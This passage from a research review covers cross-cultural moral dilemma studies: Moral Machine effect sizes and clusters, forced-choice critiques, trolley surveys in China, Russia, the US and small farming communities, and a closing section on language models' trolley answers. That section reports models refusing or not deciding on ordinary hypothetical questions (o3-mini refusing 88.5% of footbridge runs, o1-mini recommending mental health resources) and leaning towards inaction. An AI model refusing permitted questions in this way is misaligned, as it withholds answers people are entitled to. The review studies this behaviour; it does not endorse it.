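| Fit over large | 0.05 to 0.25 | 53% to 63% |
| Women over men | 0 to 0.3 | 50% to 65% |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0 to 0.2 | 50% to 60% |
| Staying on course over swerving | 0 to 0.09 | 50% to 55% |

The team also ranked individual characters, using the random scenarios in which a character appeared alone. People were 15 percentage points more likely to spare a girl than an adult man or woman, and 16 points less likely to spare a cat. The baby, the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman ranked highest, and the criminal ranked below the dog.

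### Effects without a baseline rate

In the notation introduced earlier, every AMCE is a b(c), not an a(c). It measures the difference that an attribute makes in country c. A trolley survey can also show that people in one country accept a sacrifice more readily than people in another. The Moral Machine can't, because one group dies in every scenario and the average probability of being spared is therefore 0.5 in every country. The substantial variation between countries that Awad and colleagues describe is variation in the size of effects.

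Only the preference for staying on course resembles a baseline rate, since it measures reluctance to intervene. An AMCE of 0.06 means that people kept the car on course in about 53% of decisions. But that figure averages over all kinds of victims, and the two groups were equally large in most scenarios, so it doesn't measure how many people would have the car swerve into one person to save five.

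The two kinds of measure can also give different estimates of how much countries differ. In the switch case, one of the trolley cases on the same website, China and Germany were 24 points apart. In the main experiment, all countries fell within a range of about 5 points on staying versus swerving. One possible reason is that in the switch case a man has to decide whether to act at all, while in the main experiment a machine drives into somebody either way.

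### Sorting 130 countries into three clusters

Awad and colleagues took the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents each (the range was 101 to 448,125) and calculated nine AMCEs per country. They converted each AMCE into a z-score, the number of standard deviations that a country lies above or below the average country:

z = (country's AMCE − mean of all countries) / standard deviation across countries

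Every country then has a position in a nine-dimensional space, and the distance between two countries measures how different their preferences are. The clustering uses Ward's method, which starts with each of the 130 countries in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose merger adds the least variance within clusters. The result is a tree whose three main branches are the final clusters.

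The team chose names for the branches after seeing which countries were in each. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster contains Japan, Taiwan, China, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin American countries, France and several territories with a history of French rule. The same three clusters appeared when the team used only the answers of visitors who had not opened the text descriptions, so differences in translation are unlikely to have produced them.

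The team checked the tree by cutting it into nine groups and comparing them with the nine groups of the Inglehart–Welzel map, which sorts countries by their answers to the World Values Survey. With the best possible pairing of groups, 54% of the countries matched, far more than under random assignment. One of the tree's groups puts Vietnam and Tunisia with the United States and Canada. As with the trolley cases, Vietnam's placement may reflect which Vietnamese people visited the website more than it reflects the country as a whole.

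The choice of clustering method was not clear-cut either. Awad and colleagues compared several methods using two measures of how compact and well separated the clusters are. Ward's method beat the other ways of merging clusters on one measure, but another did better on the second measure for any number of clusters below ten, including the three they reported.

Small samples make a country's AMCE noisy. If 101 people complete one session each, they make 202 decisions about age, and chance typically shifts the country's AMCE by about 0.06 in either direction. Nearly all countries lie between about 0.4 and 0.6, so an error of that size is about 30% of the range. The procedure still treats such a country as one point, as it does the United States.

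### How standardizing magnifies small differences

Z-scores put all nine attributes on the same scale, but they don't show how large the differences between countries are. With 130 countries, the range usually covers about five standard deviations, so dividing the ranges in the table by five gives a standard deviation of about 0.02 for staying on course and about 0.08 for sparing humans.

If two countries have AMCEs of 0.04 and 0.08 for staying on course, people keep the car on course in 52% of decisions in one and 54% in the other. That is a gap of two standard deviations. On sparing humans, a gap of two standard deviations would be about 8 points, for example 75% and 83%. The two gaps count equally in the clustering and in the published chart that compares the three clusters.

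Other ways of rescaling also obscure the absolute strength of a preference. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) judges language models against country scores that run from 0 for the weakest preference among 117 countries to 1 for the strongest. A score of 0.50 marks the median country, not indifference. On sparing more characters, respondents in the country that scores 0 probably spare the larger group in about 70% of decisions, and those in the country that scores 1 in about 80%, so a score of 0 does not mean a lack of concern for numbers.

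### How the clusters differ

The preference for sparing young people and people of higher status is weaker in the Eastern cluster of countries and stronger in the Southern cluster. The Southern cluster also has a stronger preference for sparing women and fit people, and a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets. The Western cluster has a stronger preference for staying on course. The preferences for sparing pedestrians over passengers and for sparing people who cross legally are about equally strong in all three clusters.

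The article reports these differences in z-scores, but in raw terms they must be modest for most attributes. The countries' AMCEs for age lie roughly between 0.4 and 0.6, so the averages of two clusters can hardly differ by more than 0.2, or 10 percentage points in the share of decisions, and the true gap is probably much smaller. The preference for women could differ by more, since the countries' AMCEs range from about 0 to 0.3.

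No cluster reverses a preference, but a few individual countries may, and only for weak preferences. Awad and colleagues write that people favored women in "nearly all" countries, and the lowest countries are also close to zero on sparing pedestrians and staying on course. For the three strongest preferences, even the lowest country is well above zero.

### Correlations with institutions and culture

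The team then examined whether the strength of a preference correlates with other characteristics of a country. The table gives Spearman's ρ, a correlation between two rankings.

| Characteristic of the country | Moral Machine result | ρ | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | Spares more characters | 0.50 | 87 |
| Individualism | Spares the young | 0.43 | 87 |
| Cultural distance from the US | Preferences further from those of the US | 0.49 | 72 |
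| Economic inequality | Spares higher status | 0.41 | 98 |
| GDP per person | Spares the lawful | 0.34 | 110 |
| Rule of law | Spares the lawful | 0.30 | 122 |
| Women's health and survival relative to men's | Spares women | 0.29 | 104 |

The directions of the effects are plausible. People in countries with stronger institutions are less lenient with jaywalkers, and people in countries where women fare better in health and at birth protect female characters more. But the effects are small. According to the supplement, a country one standard deviation higher on the rule of law has an AMCE for sparing the lawful that is about 3.4 points higher, a difference of less than 2 points in the share of decisions.

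Awad and colleagues take the correlations as a sign that their data are sound despite the self-selected sample. But the kind of person who visits such a website may also vary with a country's wealth or inequality, which weakens this argument. They raise this possibility themselves for the preference for sparing higher-status people. In unequal countries, wealthier people may be especially overrepresented among the visitors and may favor people like themselves, in which case the correlation with inequality would reflect who took part.

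Like the 23 countries in the relational mobility analysis, these countries are not independent of one another. The regressions in the supplement control for geographic distance when they relate a country's moral distance from the United States to its cultural distance, but this solves only part of the problem.

### Who visited the website

As in the trolley survey, the participants found the website themselves. About 70% were men, and most were in their 20s or 30s and had been to college. The country with the largest sample supplied about a fifth of all participants, so the worldwide figures also depend on where participants lived.

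People missing from the sample bias an AMCE only if they would react differently to an attribute than the participants did. Awad and colleagues checked this with the 492,921 visitors who filled in a survey about their age, education, gender, income, and political and religious views. No characteristic reversed any of the nine preferences. For instance, both men and women favored sparing women, but women did so more strongly.

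The article reports that gap between men and women as 0.06%. A difference that small would hardly be worth reporting, so the figure probably means 0.06 in probability, or 6 percentage points, which is 0.12 on the AMCE scale. Raising the share of women from 28% to 50% would then increase the AMCE for sparing women by about 0.03. That is a meaningful change for a weak preference, but it would not alter the ranking of the strong ones.

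In a fuller check for the United States, the team divided the American respondents into 300 cells by age, gender, income and education, and reweighted each cell to match its share of the population in a census survey. The team excluded twenty cells that had no respondents, which hold less than 4% of the population. The direction and order of the effects stayed the same, except for the preference between pedestrians and passengers.

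Reweighting assumes that a 60-year-old woman who plays a game about self-driving cars thinks like other 60-year-old women with the same income and education. Awad and colleagues call this a strong assumption and acknowledge that they would have to repeat the analysis for the other 129 countries. They also suggest that their visitors resemble the people likely to buy self-driving cars first. That is a reasonable defense for a study of car buyers, but not for an estimate of what a country's population thinks.

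### The forced choice

The Moral Machine asks people to choose between two outcomes and gives them no way to say that gender or age shouldn't matter. *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Bigman and Gray, 2020) argues that this design makes people appear to prefer unequal treatment.

The samples from the United States and Britain roughly matched the two populations in age, gender and ethnicity, and the study kept the 2,352 people who passed the attention checks. Participants answered general questions about how to program cars, each about a single attribute such as gender. Half had to choose, for example, between killing men to save women and killing women to save men. The other half could also choose to treat both groups equally. Of those who had to choose, 87.7% saved women, while 97.9% of those with the third option chose equal treatment.

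Bigman and Gray write that the answers of people who had to choose closely matched the Moral Machine results. The results match in direction but not in size, at least for gender, because even in the countries with the strongest preference for saving women, Moral Machine visitors spared them in only about 65% of decisions. Someone who slightly prefers to save women will do so when a question mentions only gender, but in a Moral Machine scenario the same person may choose based on a red light or the car's course.

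In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), Awad and colleagues argued that visitors who thought age irrelevant could have ignored it. If millions had done so, the preference for the young would have disappeared.

An AMCE of 0.49 for age means that at most 51% of the decisions could have come from people who ignore age. Such people would spare the younger group half of the time, because the other attributes are randomized, and so would contribute nothing to the AMCE. If they made a share f of the decisions, the AMCE could be at most 1 − f, even if every other decision spared the young. Yet about 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants chose to treat children and the elderly equally when they could. Either the visitors to the website held different views, or many people favor the young in particular cases but reject a rule that does so.

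The reply also criticizes the wording. Only the options that favor one group contain the word "kill", though the equal-treatment option could just as accurately be described as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had tried to address this with a second study of 843 Americans, in which the third option was to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), but for jaywalking, a small majority (53.1%) preferred to spare the people who obeyed the law. For half of the questions, support for equal treatment was 16 to 27 percentage points lower than in the first study, so the wording had some influence.

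Awad and colleagues also let visitors set a slider for each attribute after a session, with equal treatment at the midpoint, and 585,531 people moved at least one. Equal treatment was the most common position for gender, fitness, staying on course and sparing pedestrians, but not for species, number, age or law. Status was the only attribute on which the slider responses clearly contradicted the scenario decisions, since people had favored high-status characters in the scenarios but then chose equal treatment on the slider.

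The sliders are useful evidence, but they have two weaknesses. First, each slider started at an estimate of the visitor's preference from their previous decisions, which may have pulled the answers towards it. The team found a similar pattern when they counted only the sliders that people had moved, which somewhat reduces this concern. Second, the answers came from the same self-selected visitors, who had just made 13 forced choices.

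Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, note that "treat them equally" doesn't specify what a car should do. They gave 102 people nine dilemmas in which the third option was a concrete rule that ignores personal features: stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between the two kinds of victim. People chose the impartial option 90% of the time for gender and 74% for status, but only 41% for age. Staying on course was the most popular rule at 76%, followed by choosing at random at 67% and alternating at 61%.

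Support for impartiality about gender is high with all three wordings (98%, 93% and 90%). For age, it falls from 77% to 61% to 41% as the third option becomes more explicit about what will happen. The preference for the young looks real, though some people give it up when the alternative sounds attractive enough, while the preference for women looks mostly like a product of the forced choice. The latest figures have a wide margin of error because they come from only 102 participants, and neither team tested countries outside the West.

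### Other samples and formats

*Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* reports seven studies modeled on the Moral Machine, with more than 12,000 decisions by people in the United States and Denmark. The studies varied the participant's perspective, among other things. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* reports that perspective matters a great deal. People who imagined themselves as the pedestrian were the most willing to sacrifice the passenger, and those who imagined themselves as the passenger were the least willing. All groups became more willing as the number of pedestrians rose, but the gap never closed completely. Visitors to the Moral Machine judged as outside observers, so the weak preference for sparing pedestrians found there is that of people with nothing at stake.

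Judgments also depend on who is driving. In *Humans, machines, and double standards?*, participants rated how justified an action was instead of choosing between two. They rated actions that saved the most lives as more justified, in line with the Moral Machine, and always rated an action as more justified when a human driver took it than when a self-driving car did. The trolley studies involve a human agent and the Moral Machine involves a self-driving car, which may explain part of any difference between their results.

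Finally, every character in the Moral Machine is recognizable and every victim is certain to die, which Awad and colleagues concede is technologically unrealistic. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* reviews similar surveys and describes one with risky or uncertain outcomes. Its participants wanted the car to stay in its lane and make an emergency stop by default, whether or not this produced the best result. This preference for staying on course was much stronger than the 53% in the Moral Machine, where braking was impossible.

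The preference for saving more lives is the most stable result across these formats. In Bigman and Gray's first study, the question about the number of lives was the only one on which equal treatment was not the most common answer.

### Preferences and policy

Awad and colleagues compared their results with the rules that a German government commission proposed for automated driving in 2017. The rules give human life priority over animals, as the public does, and leave open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many. They prohibit any distinction by personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues didn't claim that carmakers should do whatever the public prefers, but they advised policymakers who agree with that prohibition to prepare an explanation, because the public will be angry when a self-driving car kills a child to spare an older person.

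That advice depends on a firm preference for the young, but the experiments with a third option suggest that the preference varies partly with how the question is asked. If 77% of people endorse equal treatment under one wording and 41% under another, neither figure reliably predicts how they would react to a real accident.

Another objection is that popular preferences are the wrong kind of evidence, even when measured well. Even if most people favored saving executives over homeless people, a rule to that effect would be unjust. Bigman and Gray similarly argue that if the website had forced visitors to choose between black and white pedestrians, the totals might have revealed a bias, but nobody would conclude that people want racist cars. *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* reanalyzed the answers of 51,122 visitors to measure how often they followed the principles of several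 ethical theories. The analysis left out gender, fitness and social status because none of those theories treats people differently on these grounds.

Some researchers want to combine the public's intuitions with expert judgment, which *Goodness behind a wheel* calls a hybrid methodology. In *MIT's Moral Machine Experiment*, the philosopher Zsófia Zvolenszky (2025) objects to the choice of question. She argues that the experiment drew attention away from how responsibility should be shared when cars are partly or fully automated, and calls this a major loss for policy and research.

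## Dilemma studies in national samples and small-scale societies

The large studies use convenience samples that largely miss both the general population of each country and people in small farming, herding or foraging communities. Bago and colleagues did not try to reach these communities, which are a harder test of the effects because life there differs more from life in the places where psychologists usually work.

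### Random samples in the United States, Russia and China

Ahlenius and Tännsjö (2012), in *Chinese and Westerners Respond Differently to the Trolley Dilemmas*, surveyed about 1,000 randomly selected people in each of three countries: the United States, Russia and China. In the switch case, 81% of American, 63% of Russian and 52% of Chinese respondents accepted the sacrifice. In the footbridge case, 39% of American and 22% of Chinese respondents did. Respondents in all three countries found the switch sacrifice more acceptable than the loop sacrifice. With samples this large, the margin of error for each rate is only about 3 percentage points.

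Random selection avoids the self-selection of website visitors, though people can still refuse to take part. Acceptance among Chinese participants was 6 points higher on Awad and colleagues' website than in the random sample for the switch case and 10 points higher for the footbridge case, but the two studies also asked different questions in different years.

The United States and China differ in the size of the effect as well as in the baseline rate. Acceptance falls by 42 percentage points from switch to footbridge in the United States and by 30 in China, with odds ratios of about 6.7 and 3.8, so the effect is smaller in China on either scale. The drop is also smaller in China in the website data, at 26 points compared with 33 in Germany.

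In *Cultural differences in responses to real-life and hypothetical trolley problems*, Gold, Colman and Pulford (2014) pointed out a translation problem with the Chinese rates. Americans and Russians said whether the agent "should" throw the switch, while Chinese participants said whether throwing it was "morally permissible". Someone can think an act is permissible without thinking the agent should do it, but anyone who thinks the agent should do it presumably also thinks it is permissible. The Chinese participants therefore had the easier statement to agree with, and the true gap may be wider than 29 points. This argument assumes that people answer surveys consistently, which they often don't.

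Gold and colleagues avoided the problem by asking everyone the same question, and the choice had real consequences. They set aside money for one meal each for several orphans in Uganda. Participants watched a ball move across a screen towards photographs of five of the children, who would lose their meals if it hit them. Clicking a switch sent the ball towards a sixth child, who lost a meal instead. Of the 45 British participants, 80% clicked, compared with 49% of the 61 Chinese participants. Among about 60 people from other countries who were also not native English speakers, 69% clicked, so living abroad or working in a second language probably doesn't explain the Chinese result.

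In a second experiment, British and Chinese participants read stories in their own languages. Fewer Chinese than British participants were willing to act, and the difference was larger when the stakes were meals or money than when they were lives.

All these participants came from one English university, so the experiments can't establish a baseline rate for China, but they make it less likely that wording alone produced the gap in the random samples. However, Gold and colleagues cite two studies from 2011 that found no difference. Moore and colleagues had Chinese and American participants rate 24 sacrificial scenarios, and Mikhail asked Chinese immigrants to the United States, in English, about the switch case.

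The orphan experiment also exposed a problem with rating scales. Participants rated the act from 1 (definitely wrong) to 9 (definitely right), and 31% of Chinese participants chose the neutral midpoint, compared with 4% of British participants. Earlier research had found that East Asians use midpoints more often than Westerners. When a country's average rating is near the middle of the scale, as most were in the 45-country study, it may therefore partly reflect a habit of choosing the midpoint. This habit can also shrink the measured effect, because people who answer 5 to both versions of a dilemma add nothing to the difference between them.

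### Crowdworkers and a broader American panel

In *Online panels in social science research*, Chandler, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2019) gave the same dilemmas to two American samples at the same time, one from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's crowdworking platform, and one from Prime Panels, a service that pools the online panels market researchers use. Everyone first took a short screening test that asked for synonyms of four English words. Each participant then imagined either driving a trolley with failed brakes that they could turn onto a track with one person, or being able to push a bystander in front of a trolley, and said whether they would sacrifice that person to save five. The table gives the share who said they would probably or definitely do so, with d calculated from the odds ratio.

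| Sample | People | Turn the trolley | Push the bystander | Gap in points | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 446 | 78.2% | 30.5% | 48 | 1.16 |
| Crowdworkers new to the dilemma | 173 | 85.5% | 34.4% | 51 | 1.33 |
| Panel, passed the screening test | 534 | 89.3% | 31.4% | 58 | 1.60 |
| Panel, failed the screening test | 248 | 79.8% | 37.8% | 42 | 1.03 |

The order is the same in every row, but the size of the effect varies. Crowdworkers and panel members who passed the test had nearly identical rates for pushing but differed by 11 points on turning the trolley, so a match on one baseline rate would have been a poor predictor of a match on the other. People who failed the test were closer to 50% on both versions than the panel members who passed, as expected if some of them answered carelessly.

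Familiarity with the dilemma probably accounts for some of the difference between the platforms. Of the crowdworkers, 61% had seen a trolley problem before, compared with 11% of the panel members who passed the test. When Chandler and colleagues dropped the crowdworkers who knew the problem, the difference in d fell from 0.44 to 0.27. They report that the difference disappeared, but that is too strong, and it lost statistical significance partly because only 173 crowdworkers were left. Controlling for age, education, marital status and race did not remove the original difference, so reweighting the crowdworkers to match the population on those characteristics probably would not have either.

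Chandler and colleagues checked how closely the two samples resembled the country by comparing them with the American National Election Studies, a survey that uses a high-quality probability sample. That survey did not include the trolley dilemma, so the comparison covers only the participants' characteristics.

| | Crowdworkers | Panel, passed | Probability sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean age | 36 | 46 | 50 |
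| College degree or higher | 65% | 52% | 27% |
| Atheist or agnostic | 39% | 17% | 13% |

The panel is closer to the population on all three measures, but it still has nearly twice the population's share of graduates. It isn't a representative sample, so its 89% for turning the trolley can't be taken as the American rate. The 2012 random sample gave 81% for the switch case and the crowdworkers gave 78%, but each group answered a slightly different question.

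Direct evidence from random samples thus covers three countries, one of which was asked a different question from the other two. It is reasonable to infer that the general population of other countries also prefers the switch sacrifice to the footbridge one, because this order has held in every kind of sample so far, including the random ones. The size of the gap is less certain, since it differed by 10 points even between two online samples from the same country. For most countries, estimates of baseline rates are little more than guesses based on volunteers.

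### A Maya community and a village in Nicaragua

Abarbanell and Hauser (2010), in *Mayan morality*, presented dilemmas in the Tseltal language to people in a farming community in Mexico. They replaced some unfamiliar machinery, for example with a truck speeding towards five pedestrians. Like people elsewhere, participants disapproved more of sacrifices that involved contact with the victim and used him as a means.

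Maya participants did not show omission bias, the tendency to judge a harmful act as worse than an equally harmful failure to act. In stories about a truck, a bystander either calls a man into its path or fails to warn a man who is already walking into it. The participants judged both about equally bad. According to The Psychologist, the researchers suspect this is because people in the community have close ties and many obligations to one another. Those obligations may make letting a neighbor die as much of a betrayal as causing his death.

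Winking and Koster (2021), in *Small-scale utilitarianism*, studied responses to moral dilemmas in a Nicaraguan village of about 350 Mayangna and Miskito people, who grow most of their own food. They had the trolley stories translated into Mayangna and added versions about a cattle stampede. In one, a man can close a gate so that the cattle run towards one man instead of five. In the other, he can push a man sitting on a fence into the opening, which kills the man and stops the cattle. An assistant read the stories aloud while participants looked at drawings.

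In 2018, 95 people said whether they would act. In 2019, 120 people rated the man's decision on a five-point scale from "very bad" to "very good", with smiling and frowning faces to help those who couldn't read.

| Year and question | Story | Switch or gate | Push | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, would act | Trolley | 93.5% | 78.1% | 0.77 |
| 2018, would act | Stampede | 93.9% | 62.1% | 1.24 |
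| 2019, rating | Trolley | 3.70 | 3.64 | 0.06 |
| 2019, rating | Stampede | 3.68 | 3.44 | 0.24 |

(The 2018 values of d come from the odds ratios.) Acceptance was very high. The 2018 rates for the switch and the gate were higher than in any of the 42 countries in Awad and colleagues' survey, and only Vietnam's footbridge rate exceeded the lower of the two 2018 rates for pushing. For every story in 2019, at least 60% of participants rated the act good or very good.

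The effect of pushing is harder to assess. It was statistically significant in only one of the four comparisons, the 2018 stampede. The 15-point drop in the 2018 trolley stories was in the usual direction, but with about 30 people per version it could easily be due to chance. The 2019 study had about 60 people per version, enough to rule out a large effect. For its trolley stories, the true d could be as high as 0.4, but not near the 1.35 that Klein and colleagues found between the switch and footbridge cases. The push stories change both intention and personal force, as the footbridge case does, so a d near zero would be a real difference from how students and website visitors respond.

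The change of question could explain why the results differ between the two years. Someone may hesitate to push a man but still call it a good decision when another person does. The first study also had a reliability problem. Among the 47 people interviewed twice, usually at least a week apart, the share who refused to act rose from 8.5% to 27.7%. This 19-point rise among the same people in one village is larger than the 17-point gap between Germany and China on the footbridge case. Winking and Koster suspect that other interviews held just before the dilemmas contributed to the rise.

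Like the Maya community, the village showed no omission bias. Ratings for calling a man into danger and for failing to warn him differed by 0.07 points in the truck stories and 0.15 in the stampede stories, with the active version rated slightly higher in both. But the two communities had very different baselines, since the Maya participants had judged the act and the omission about equally bad, while the Nicaraguan villagers judged them about equally good.

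Participants answered aloud to an interviewer rather than on a website, so they might have agreed with the man in the story out of politeness. Winking and Koster think this unlikely, because the 2018 study didn't ask for agreement and the villagers had readily condemned other behavior in earlier research. The villagers' unprompted comments also matched their ratings. Many said that one death was better than five, and one added that burying five people would be a lot of work for the community.

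The assistant answered questions with phrases like "one would die" rather than "killed", to avoid suggesting that the act was right or wrong. This wording could have raised acceptance, since it leaves out who does the killing.

Unlike almost all the others, this sample covers nearly the whole population it describes. About three quarters of the village's adults took part in 2018, and every available adult did in 2019. Self-selection therefore does not distort the rates, but they describe only one village.

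### The Yali and the fear of revenge

The Yali, who live in the highlands of Papua in Indonesia, chose to sacrifice one man to save five less often than any other population tested, according to Winking and Koster's description of a study by Sorokowski and colleagues. The team's explanation is that the victim's relatives would try to avenge his death, as is common in Yali culture.

If that's right, the refusals don't show that the Yali care more about rules against killing. Yali participants may refuse because they expect that killing one man will lead to more deaths, including their own. The story specifies five deaths or one, but participants can consider consequences it leaves out. One elderly participant in the Nicaraguan village also mentioned revenge by the victim's family, but still approved because the five survived.

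*The Search for Predictable Moral Partners* (Turpin, Walker and colleagues, 2020) reports four studies with 1,457 Americans and 81 people from traditional communities in Papua. Participants saw someone who sacrificed one person for five as less moral and less predictable than someone who let the five die. This fits Awad and colleagues' reputation theory of why acceptance is low where relational mobility is low. The Nicaraguan village fits the theory less well. New partners are presumably hard to find among its 350 people, many of them related, yet acceptance was higher there than in nearly all of the 42 countries. Nobody measured relational mobility in the village, so this isn't a direct test.

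The highest and lowest acceptance rates in this literature both come from small farming communities, so an average for "small-scale societies" would be of little use, and findings from one community can't be generalized to the others.

### Deliberate and accidental harm in ten societies

The broadest study of intention in small-scale societies did not use trolley cases. For *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016) interviewed 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small-scale, including Hadza hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, Himba herders in Namibia, and villagers on the Fijian island of Yasawa. The other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a village in Ukraine.

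Participants heard stories in which someone hits a person, poisons a village well, steals a bag or breaks a food taboo. In some versions the character acts deliberately, and in others by accident, for example by mistaking someone else's bag for his own. Other versions don't state the intention but give the character a motive for the act or a reason to avoid it. Participants then rated how bad the act was, how much punishment it deserved and how it would affect the character's reputation.

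Across all ten societies, a deliberate or motivated act had about five times the odds of a judgment one step more severe. The increase was about twentyfold for theft, sevenfold for poisoning and 1.5-fold for the food taboo. Intent had the largest effects in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa. It had no significant overall effect among the Himba or on Yasawa, where it made no significant difference in any of the four stories. Barrett and colleagues note that researchers have reported norms against speculating about other people's reasons in that part of the Pacific.

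The results for individual societies are imprecise. Each society had about 32 participants, who each heard four stories, so a comparison of deliberate and accidental theft on Yasawa, with motives counted as intent, rests on about 16 answers on each side. The evidence that societies vary is stronger than the evidence for any one society's place in the ranking.

The ten-society study by Barrett and colleagues does not show that people on Yasawa would judge the loop and switch cases alike. The bystander diverts the trolley on purpose in both cases, so neither death is an accident in the sense the study tested. The cases differ on Thomson's test, which participants can apply by looking at the tracks, without guessing at anyone's thoughts. The results would matter more for the theory that people object to using a victim as a means because of what it reveals about the agent's mind. That theory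 predicts a weak effect where people pay little attention to intentions, but the study did not test this prediction.

One of its other stories is closer to a sacrificial dilemma. A man strikes someone to reach a bucket and put out a fire, using muscular force against one person to prevent a greater harm. Participants in virtually every society, including Yasawa, judged this far less harshly than an ordinary assault, and they also excused self-defense. But the person he strikes is an obstacle, not a means of putting out the fire, much like the man Joe pushes aside to reach the switch in one of Greene and colleagues' stories. A blow is also much less serious than a death.

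## Language models given the same dilemmas

Researchers have given language models the trolley cases and the Moral Machine scenarios as written questions, usually many times, and compared the answers with people's. Most models put the switch and footbridge cases in the same order as people do. The effects are often much larger in models than in people, and the models' baseline rates change so much with the wording of the question that a rate measured with only one wording means little.

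### The switch and footbridge cases

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compares five leading models, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, with and without an extended reasoning step before answering. All five judged it permissible to pull the lever in the switch case. In Many Labs 2, 71% of people did, so the models gave the majority's answer but did not reproduce the disagreement among people.

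*How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) tested both cases under several wordings. It started from a 2025 study by Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl, which found that OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini accepted the sacrifices more often than GPT-4o, which answers without a reasoning step. Their prompt named the trolley problem without describing it, asked "Should I pull the lever?" and demanded a yes or no. In March 2026, Himmelreich gave this prompt and several rewordings to four OpenAI models, 100 times each. One rewording described the scenario in full, and another asked whether the act was morally permissible. The table shows the percentage of all runs in which the model accepted the sacrifice.

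| | Switch, original | Switch, described | Switch, "permissible" | Footbridge, original | Footbridge, described | Footbridge, "permissible" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 | 100 | 99 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 100 | 100 | 7 | 0 | 92 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 2 | 71 | 53 |
| o3 (reasoning) | 86 | 94 | 97 | 5 | 43 | 9 |
| People, Many Labs 2 | | | 71 | | | 17 |

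Every model accepted the switch sacrifice more often than the footbridge one under each of these wordings, and under a fourth that swapped the order of "yes" and "no". All 16 comparisons therefore match the human ranking of the two cases.

Language models don't reliably reproduce the size of the human gap between the switch and footbridge dilemmas. When Himmelreich asked about permissibility, the gap was 54 points for people, 99 for GPT-4o, 88 for o3, 47 for o3-mini and 8 for GPT-4o-mini. Although o3-mini came closest to the human gap, it accepted the switch sacrifice 29 points more often than people did and the footbridge sacrifice 36 points more often.

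Himmelreich concludes that reasoning does not make the models more willing to pull the lever, since all four do so almost every time once the prompt describes the scenario or asks about permissibility. In the footbridge case, the two reasoning models accepted pushing the man more often than GPT-4o did, by 2 to 71 points depending on the wording. However, *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026) reports that ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet both refused to push him in a footbridge story from an earlier human experiment, although a sizable share of its participants would have done so.

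### Refusals

A model's acceptance rate also depends on how the researcher counts runs in which it gives no clear answer. Himmelreich ran the original prompt 1,000 times per model before trying the rewordings. On the switch case, GPT-4o answered yes in 30% of runs and no in 21%. In 35% it discussed the problem without deciding, and in 14% it refused to answer. Its acceptance rate is therefore 30% of all runs but 59% of the runs with a clear answer.

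The problem is worse for o3-mini on the footbridge case, which it refused to answer in 88.5% of runs. It accepted the sacrifice in 3% of all runs, or 30% of those that contained an answer. Some refusals have nothing to do with ethics. In Pfeffer and colleagues' data, o1-mini treated the footbridge story as a real crisis 28 times and recommended mental health resources.

Himmelreich argues that the request for advice ("Should I") triggers the refusals, and that they are not evidence of a moral stance. The results for GPT-4o support this, because it stopped refusing on the switch case when asked about permissibility instead. Researchers who exclude refusals or count them as rejections will mistake a safety feature for a moral judgment.

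Nine days after the first test, Himmelreich sent the same prompt to the same version of GPT-4o, and it accepted the sacrifice in the switch dilemma in 14% of runs, down from 30%. The two tests had 1,000 and 100 runs, so the drop is very unlikely to be due to chance. Himmelreich suspects that OpenAI had changed a safety filter or some other software around the model. A model's baseline rate can therefore change even when its version stays the same.

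### Yes, no and inaction

A model that rejects a sacrifice may be reluctant to act, or it may just tend to answer "no". Researchers can separate the two by asking both whether to act and whether to refrain. In an invented example, a model answers yes to "Should I act?" in 30% of runs, and no to "Should I refrain from acting?" in 60%. Both answers favor acting, so its average support for acting is 45%, and its tendency to answer "no" lowers support by 15 points on the first question and raises it by 15 on the second. If 55% of people favor acting, the model is 10 points more reluctant than they are, but the first question alone would show a gap of 25 points.

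In the first study of *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave several models and a representative sample of 285 Americans 22 dilemmas, some of which set saving more people against a moral rule. The models endorsed inaction more often than people did. Two further preregistered studies, with 474 and 491 people, confirmed this omission bias and showed that most models, unlike people, were also biased towards answering "no". The second of these used everyday dilemmas from Reddit. The preprint lists GPT-4o as the only exception to the "no" bias.

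In a fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared models before and after fine-tuning, the additional training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. They concluded that the biases probably come from fine-tuning. If so, the biases reflect what a company rewarded rather than human opinion in the training text.

Because it compares models with a representative sample, this is one of the few studies that can be used to estimate baseline rates, though only for Americans. Not all models tend to answer "no". When Himmelreich asked GPT-4o-mini whether one should pull the lever, it answered yes in every run, but it also answered yes in 91% of runs when asked whether one should *not* pull it. Both reasoning models were consistent, accepting the sacrifice under either wording whenever they gave a clear answer. Researchers are still refining these measurements. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral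 Judgment* (2026) splits the bias into four parts (stance, position, word and verdict), and *OMIT the Action* (2026) proposes a measure of omission bias that is meant to be unaffected by how the question is framed.

### Familiar stories

The models Cheung and colleagues tested avoided action more than people did, but models given the switch case pulled the lever more often than people do, possibly because the case is famous. The training text of any large model almost certainly contains the standard trolley cases many times, along with the finding that most people accept the switch sacrifice and reject the footbridge one. A model that reproduces this pattern may be repeating its training text rather than responding to the story.

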